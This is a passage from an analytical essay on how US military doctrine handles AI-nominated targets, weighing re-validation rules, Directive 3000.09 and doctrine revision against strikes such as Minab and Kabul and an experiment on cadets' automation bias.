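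Each new check takes time, and the radar may move again while staff are estimating the risk near the house. The Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge that validating a target and choosing how to engage it can already be time-consuming. But staff have to do most of these checks anyway. A rule that specified which approvals a change cancelled could even save time, because on Wednesday staff would know to redo the aimpoint and the risk estimate without repeating the validation.

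Repeated alerts are a more serious problem. Suppose 3,000 targets are on the list and software revises each record once an hour. If every revision raised an alert, staff would get 72,000 a day. Five analysts working twelve hours each could give each alert three seconds, and they would soon learn to dismiss them. If only two percent of the targets changed in a way that mattered each day, there would be 60 alerts, and the analysts could spend an hour on each. The rule is therefore practical only with sensible thresholds for raising an alert, such as a minimum distance moved. A headquarters short of staff would be tempted to set them too high.

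Defenders of the present text can argue that it needs no addition. The Joint Chiefs want staff to keep developing and assessing targets so that they remain "viable and validated" as conditions change. The coordination board gives the next day's plan a final review, and staff confirm planned targets again at execution. On this argument, it doesn't matter how often the record changes as long as the last check before the strike uses current facts.

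That seems right about what staff must establish, but it is less convincing about how they would know what to recheck. Someone who confirms the radar on Wednesday morning compares it with the record on the screen, and without a log, that record doesn't show that the estimate is two versions old. The existing text puts the checks at fixed points in the process and relies on people to remember what the earlier approvals covered.

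The public text may also be incomplete. The Joint Chiefs refer readers to separate instructions for the details of target development and collateral damage estimates. A rule on expiry or re-validation could already exist in one of those instructions, in the restricted ALSSA manual or in a command's own orders. The 2018 edition supports only the narrower claim that the public doctrine has no such rule for machine nominations.

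### Directive 3000.09 and the civilian-harm policy

A rule for nominations could also come from policy outside joint doctrine. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, governs autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems, including remotely operated armed platforms. It could apply to software on an armed drone that points out targets to the operator. It applies less clearly to a headquarters program that proposes targets for any aircraft or artillery unit to strike, because such a program is not obviously part of a weapon.

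The directive's best-known principle, which The Cove quotes, is that systems must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Even if that principle covered the headquarters program, it would not specify how long a validation lasts or what happens to it when the target moves.

The directive has been under revision. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed the January 2023 version as the latest. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a presidential memorandum of June 5 ordered an update within 90 days, by September 3, and a review every year after that. The update was still pending in July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* called for tighter definitions. A new version could have changed the directive's scope, so the 2023 wording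 is not a safe guide to the rules at the end of 2026.

CSIS proposes treating the whole kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. That would bring nomination software much more clearly within the directive. It could also help with target records that change, since reviewers of the whole chain would have to consider how one program's update affects the next. Congress may act separately. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported a committee vote, which does not make law.

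The department's policy on civilian harm is Instruction 3000.17, *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response*, from December 2023. *DTM-26-001* (2026), a memorandum issued on June 9 under the department's new name, the Department of War, still lists the instruction as a reference. This suggests the instruction was in force in June, but it does not show how closely commands follow it. The instruction bears most directly on changes in who is near a target, whether a person or a program nominated the target. As a general policy on civilian harm, it does not settle whether a nomination is planned or unanticipated.

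### How a joint publication changes

A rule on changing records would most naturally go into Joint Publication 3-60. The Joint Chiefs of Staff manual *Joint Doctrine Development and Revision Process* (November 13, 2025) gives the procedure for revising joint doctrine. The Joint Staff's education and doctrine division manages the procedure and decides which of four routes a proposal takes.

| Route | What it is for | Main steps |
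|---|---|---|
| Full revision, nominally 300 days | Changes to a publication's scope or approach | 28 days of comment on the plan, 90 days of drafting, then about 120 days of review |
| 100-day change | Limited updates to procedures, terms or sections | 30 days of drafting and 30 days of comment on the affected text |
| Urgent change | Dangers to personnel, limits on operational effectiveness, or sudden changes in priorities | A decision within 7 business days, normally 14 days of drafting, then 3 working days of comment |
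| Administrative change | Spelling, punctuation and formatting | Approval by the head of the division |

In a full revision, the services, combatant commands and other members of the doctrine community comment on the draft, and a working group settles disputes by consensus or, if necessary, by vote. Combat support agencies, such as the Defense Intelligence Agency, normally have no vote, although a new rule might require intelligence agencies to vet targets more often. After the working group, the draft goes through legal review, approval and signature.

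An organization that objects strongly to a draft can submit a "critical" comment, backed by a memo from a general, an admiral or a civilian of equal rank. One accepted ground is that the draft omits an operationally significant topic and leaves a "doctrinal void". A command that thought software-nominated targets needed a re-validation rule could object on that ground, although the working group could reject the comment.

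A short passage on which changes to a target record cancel an estimate or a validation would probably fit in a 100-day change. Redefining the four target types would more likely need a full revision. Either proposal would be stronger if a command had already tried version logs or expiry dates, because the Joint Chiefs of Staff expect doctrine to reflect existing capabilities, best practice and validated lessons from operations and exercises.

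A command without that evidence could propose a joint doctrine note, which describes an emerging practice without binding anyone and normally takes about 100 days. The doctrine division reviews each note every year. After a review, the note's contents may move into a joint publication, or the division may withdraw the note.

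## What strikes and experiments show about the safeguards

A re-validation rule, like the doctrinal labels, is worth having only if the checks it would trigger protect civilians. It makes sense to argue over which machine nominations count as planned if planned targets get closer scrutiny than targets of opportunity, but the label makes little difference to the people near the target if officers approve whatever software proposes. The public evidence on both points is patchy and comes mainly from a few strikes that went wrong, some figures on speed, and an experiment with military cadets.

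### A school on a prepared list

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, the United States struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. Iranian officials reported at least 175 dead, according to The New York Times (2026).

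The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so most of the details come from officials who spoke anonymously. In *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen reports for CNN that investigators from outside US Central Command gave the command their findings in April. Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the interviews had revealed, although commanders who were still ordering strikes could have used that information. By early July, the Pentagon had also not requested the third stage of the usual damage assessment, in which analysts review all the intelligence on a strike. A US official told CNN that the investigation replaced that stage.

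Nobody has published the label Central Command gave the school. But Senator Tim Kaine (2026) wrote in a letter to the defense secretary that the school was on "preselected lists of targets" for the first strikes. Central Command officers had prepared coordinates for it, according to The New York Times, and a Tomahawk cruise missile hit it. Under the 2018 definitions, the school was therefore almost certainly a planned target, and probably a scheduled one.

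The target record for the building was about ten years out of date. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps develop targets, still coded the building as military, although a fence separated it from the naval base by 2016. The watchtowers had also been removed, three public entrances opened and the walls painted blue and pink. A Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found a play area in Google Earth images from as early as 2017.

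Kaine cites public reporting that an analyst questioned the entry as early as 2019, yet staff went on revalidating the school as a military target. Giving validations an expiry date would have helped only if it had required someone to look at new imagery. Regular reviews would not have saved the school if each one had relied on the same old data.

According to The New York Times, intelligence officers are supposed to check old Defense Intelligence Agency data against imagery or data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. The newspaper also reported that Iran's navy had not been a priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, which had concentrated on missiles and on other countries. A target bank built over decades can therefore include both files that analysts study constantly and files they hardly touch, all with the same status.

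CNN's sources also said that, shortly before the war, senior commanders received messages warning that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted" (Reed, 2026, *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre*). The targets went onto a strike list anyway. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform. Two sources told Cohen that commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. These accounts all rely on CNN's reporting, so they do not corroborate one another.

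If they are right, the school was both a planned target and a hurried one. It had been in the database for years, but the decision to strike it came late and under pressure. The school was a fixed site, so it did not create that pressure, and the United States and Israel chose the day the war began. On the strict reading of the duty to take feasible precautions, a shortage of time that the attackers had created would be a poor excuse. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

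The Minab strike shows that planned status does not guarantee a recent check. One case among thousands of strikes cannot show whether planned targets are safer on average. The deliberate process also gave people several chances to catch the mistake: an analyst's doubt, automatic alerts and an expected imagery check. A target found that morning would have had no seven-year-old note in its file. People passed up those chances, but an investigator can at least identify who did.

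NPR reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had drastically scaled back an office that Congress had created to prevent accidental strikes on civilians. If most of the staff responsible for looking for such mistakes had gone, the failure can't be blamed entirely on the targeting categories.

### What software contributed at Minab

The error in the record is older than Project Maven, so the software cannot have caused it. It remains unclear whether the software helped put the faulty entry on a list of targets to strike.

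Early reports mostly attributed the Iran school strike to human error rather than AI. Officials who had looked at AI models and data-processing programs as part of the inquiry told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that the strike probably reflected human error. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reached the same conclusion from its own sources.

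Other accounts give software a larger part. Klare calls its role unclear, but also writes that the school had ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, according to Central Command's preliminary assessment. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that AI had helped with the targeting and that he believed a person had made the final decision. EconoTimes notes that this was Petraeus's own assessment.

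These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A person can fail to update a record, software can rank the outdated entry, and another person can approve it. Woodcock and Dorsey make this argument about Minab, writing that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence and that the more important danger is that it amplifies existing failures and makes them routine. On that account, asking whether "AI or a human" made the mistake overlooks how the two combine.

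Much of this can happen without AI. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, the CIA used outdated maps and mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, and the airstrike killed three Chinese citizens. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because the workforce was spread thin. As at Minab, the target came from a prepared file, and each office seems to have trusted that another had checked it.

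Software might also have prevented the strike. The Decoder, citing a Los Angeles Times report, describes a proposal to check targets automatically against public services such as Google Maps, which could flag anomalies for a person to review. Such a check could well have flagged a building with a visible playground. But if CNN's sources are right, the commanders already had warnings and went ahead, so another flag would have changed the outcome only if it had blocked the strike until someone cleared it.

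### Strikes on people without a file

On August 29, 2021, during the American evacuation of Kabul, a drone strike on a car killed 10 civilians, seven of them children. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) places it in a series of preventable strikes, from the 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people to the Minab strike.

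The Kabul strike was in most respects the opposite of Minab. Forces had no old file on the driver, an aid worker, so by the list test the car was apparently an unanticipated target. But drones had followed the car for about eight hours, which gave them plenty of fresh information. The Air Force's inspector general, who reviewed the strike, blamed confirmation bias and breakdowns in communication. The operators suspected an Islamic State attack and interpreted the driver's ordinary errands as preparations for one.

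The two strikes suggest that deliberate and dynamic targeting typically fail in different ways. In deliberate targeting, facts can go out of date after a board has accepted them. In dynamic targeting, a small team can misread what it is watching, with nobody outside the team to question its interpretation. Requiring staff to check current imagery would have helped at Minab. In Kabul the imagery was already current, so a second team with no stake in the first team's interpretation would have been more useful. Treating every machine nomination as unanticipated would send more targets through dynamic targeting, so it could replace errors of the first kind with errors of the second.

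Software detected the target of a dynamic strike in Syria in 2019. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes a raid by American special forces on the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha. Most surveillance was on the compound, but Maven's computer vision detected a vehicle about 300 meters away that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and tore off the arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm laborers on their way home from an olive press.

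The US military rejected Barakat's claim that civilians had come to harm and never released the results of a second review, so what the men were doing there remains in dispute. If the software detected a vehicle, it was correct, but the commander still had to decide during the raid whether the people inside were fighters. The Barisha vehicle appeared in a similar way to the launcher in Case B, but unlike a launcher, a car is not military by nature.

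These strikes cannot show which category harms civilians more often. Comparing the two would require a count of all strikes of each type, including the thousands that harmed no civilians, and no such count seems to be public for the Iran war. The military may not have good figures either, since Odom observes that divisions in exercises do not track damage separately for deliberate and dynamic strikes.

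Even a full count could mislead. Suppose a force makes 1,000 planned strikes, 900 in the desert and 100 in cities, and 1,000 dynamic strikes, 100 in the desert and 900 in cities. If one desert strike in 100 and one city strike in ten harms civilians, whether planned or dynamic, then 19 planned strikes and 91 dynamic ones would harm civilians. Dynamic targeting would look almost five times as dangerous, but only because more of the dynamic strikes were in cities. A fair comparison would need to match strikes by place, type of target and weapon.

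### Forty-five seconds a target

The best-known figure for the speed of human review dates from early 2024, when Katrina Manson of Bloomberg reported one officer's estimate that he could sign off on as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. That is 45 seconds per target instead of 120. At those rates, one officer would need about 12 and a half hours to sign off on 1,000 targets with Maven, and more than 33 hours without it.

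The estimate comes from one person and predates the version of Maven that US forces used in Iran. It is also unclear what "sign off" meant. Forty-five seconds may be enough to confirm that an image shows a tank in an empty field, but it would be far too short to work out why software had linked two phones to enemy officers, as someone would have to do for the apartment block in Case C.

A faster rate does not prove that officers think less about each target. According to Klare, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, has said that commanders once had to consult eight or nine systems and now have one. If most of the 75 seconds that Maven saved had been spent switching between screens, the officer might still be spending as long on the decision itself. Testing this would require measuring how many nominations officers reject at each speed, or adding known errors to the queue and counting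 how many they catch. The military has not published either figure.

Newer numbers count strikes, so they don't show how long an officer spent reviewing each target. Strikes in Iran hit 1,000 or more targets on the first day, or about one every 86 seconds, but many people worked in parallel and much of the preparation was done earlier. Former officials still told O'Connor that the systems had largely worked as programmed and that the people behind them may be unable to keep up.

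Early reports on Gaza suggested that officers had only seconds to decide on each target that Israel's Lavender system proposed. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, consider those reports probably incorrect. They think Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that its commanders had agreed to accept. If so, the decisive human choice was setting that threshold, which commanders did once for many targets, and measuring the seconds spent on each target would miss it.

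How much review a nomination needs also depends on how often the software is wrong. According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times cites, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent. These figures are old for software of this kind, and they measure object recognition before analysts have removed any detections. But if an officer had received 80 unfiltered detections an hour at 60 percent accuracy, 32 of them would have been wrong.

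At a congressional hearing in Washington on September 16, 2026, witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). These critics offered testimony rather than measurements, but the Minab strike gives their warning some support. By most accounts, people approved that strike without checking whether the building was still part of the base.

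### Cadets and wrong advice

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin ran one of the few experiments on how future officers handle advice from software. In May 2025 they tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They looked for automation bias, the tendency to rely on automation more than its accuracy warrants, and algorithm aversion, the reluctance to use it when it is right. They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university, drawn from a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries.

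Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or to the enemy by looking at the taper of its wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person classified ten partly hidden aircraft, with either ten or seven seconds for each. They gave a first answer, and in most rounds they then received a suggestion, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers varied at random whether the suggestion was right. They also varied whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing.

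Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias using the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the suggestion against a visual guide.

| Result | West Point cadets | Young public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong AI suggestion, as a share of the easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Estimated chance of switching to the AI's answer when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
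| Rounds counted as rejecting correct AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and trust in it. In a questionnaire, cadets on balance disagreed that AI is more accurate than people, while young members of the public agreed. The researchers think military education may explain the gap but acknowledge that the experiment cannot prove it.

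The 3.9 percent figure makes the cadets look safer than they were, because it seems to count all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. Among rounds with wrong advice, the estimate was 8.3 percent. Even that probably understates the risk when a person and the AI disagree, because in some of those rounds the person's first answer already matched the wrong suggestion, so they had no reason to switch.

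The figures for rejecting good advice need even more caution. Kahn and colleagues say their analysis covers cases in which the AI contradicted the cadet's first answer, but it appears to include rounds in which the AI agreed. The analysis covers 516 rounds, and 236 cadets with five easier rounds each, and AI advice in four of the nine possible conditions, would produce only about 524 rounds with any AI advice. A cadet who answered correctly, saw the AI agree and kept the answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. This would explain why the rates are so high and so similar in the two groups, and it makes them weak evidence that officers distrust good software.

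Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when an adviser, human or AI, was described as extensively tested. Young members of the public hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers. The tested adviser in this experiment was wrong as often as the untested one, although paying attention to testing is sensible in general. A doctrinal label such as "validated" on a target record might similarly make a careful officer more willing to accept the entry, even one that nobody had looked at since 2016. The experiment did not test this, but could easily be adapted to do so.

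Deference is probably more likely in a headquarters than in this experiment. The cadets gave an answer before they saw the suggestion, whereas an officer at a Maven screen usually sees the machine nomination first. The cadets could also check each suggestion against a guide that was always correct, but at Minab the reference data were wrong. The cadets made ten decisions in a survey that took about 12 minutes, without the fatigue of a long shift or any danger to friendly forces.

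Accurate software may make review harder still. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more of these errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. An officer who has seen 500 correct nominations in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be a mistake, such as a school.

Small error rates add up when officers review targets quickly. If one in ten of an officer's 80 nominations an hour were wrong, and the officer let wrong ones through at the cadets' estimated rate of 8.3 percent, a wrong target would pass about every hour and a half. That rate comes from a simple task with pictures of aircraft, so the result gives only a sense of scale. Still, a force that relied on one quick check would have reason to want a second one later, such as the confirmation at execution that joint doctrine already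 requires.

The experiment also covered only errors of commission, in which people act on bad advice. It could not measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the system gave no alert, and it did not test orders from above. Kahn and colleagues note that if standard procedures tell staff to trust an algorithm more than it deserves, the fault lies with the organization, not the operator's judgment. If CNN's account of Minab is accurate, the system gave an alert and senior commanders decided to go ahead, so that strike fits neither error well, and training junior officers to question software would not have stopped the commanders.

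### Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi looked for the effect of targeting software in the record of a whole campaign. In December 2017, the military brought Maven's algorithms to Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia used by US special forces. It had trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. Shabibi's investigation, which Airwars published on November 18, 2026, found that civilian harm increased with the introduction of AI and no evidence that the software had reduced it.

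The timing alone cannot show that Maven was responsible. In March 2017, about nine months before the software arrived, President Trump declared parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which loosened the rules for strikes there. A more aggressive campaign could have harmed more civilians with or without Maven. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, described Somalia at the time as "more of a free-for-all" than Iraq, Syria or Afghanistan. Somalia is therefore also a poor guide to how the software would perform under stricter commanders.

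Total harm can also rise simply because a force carries out more strikes. If a force went from 20 strikes a year to 60 and one in ten harmed civilians throughout, harmful strikes would triple from two to six. Software that helped staff find more targets would still have contributed to the increase, but through its speed rather than through more mistakes, so a better identification model would not fix the problem.

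The finding is stronger evidence against the claim that AI made targeting safer. If Maven had greatly improved accuracy, one might expect some sign of it in the record, and Shabibi found none. The looser rules could still have masked a smaller benefit. The software of 2017 also mainly recognized objects in video and did not rank target lists or suggest weapons, so the Somali record is little evidence about the tools that US forces used in Iran. To separate Maven's effect from other factors, a researcher would need to compare the strikes it assisted with similar strikes from the same months that it did not assist. The military classifies the number of strikes that Maven assisted.
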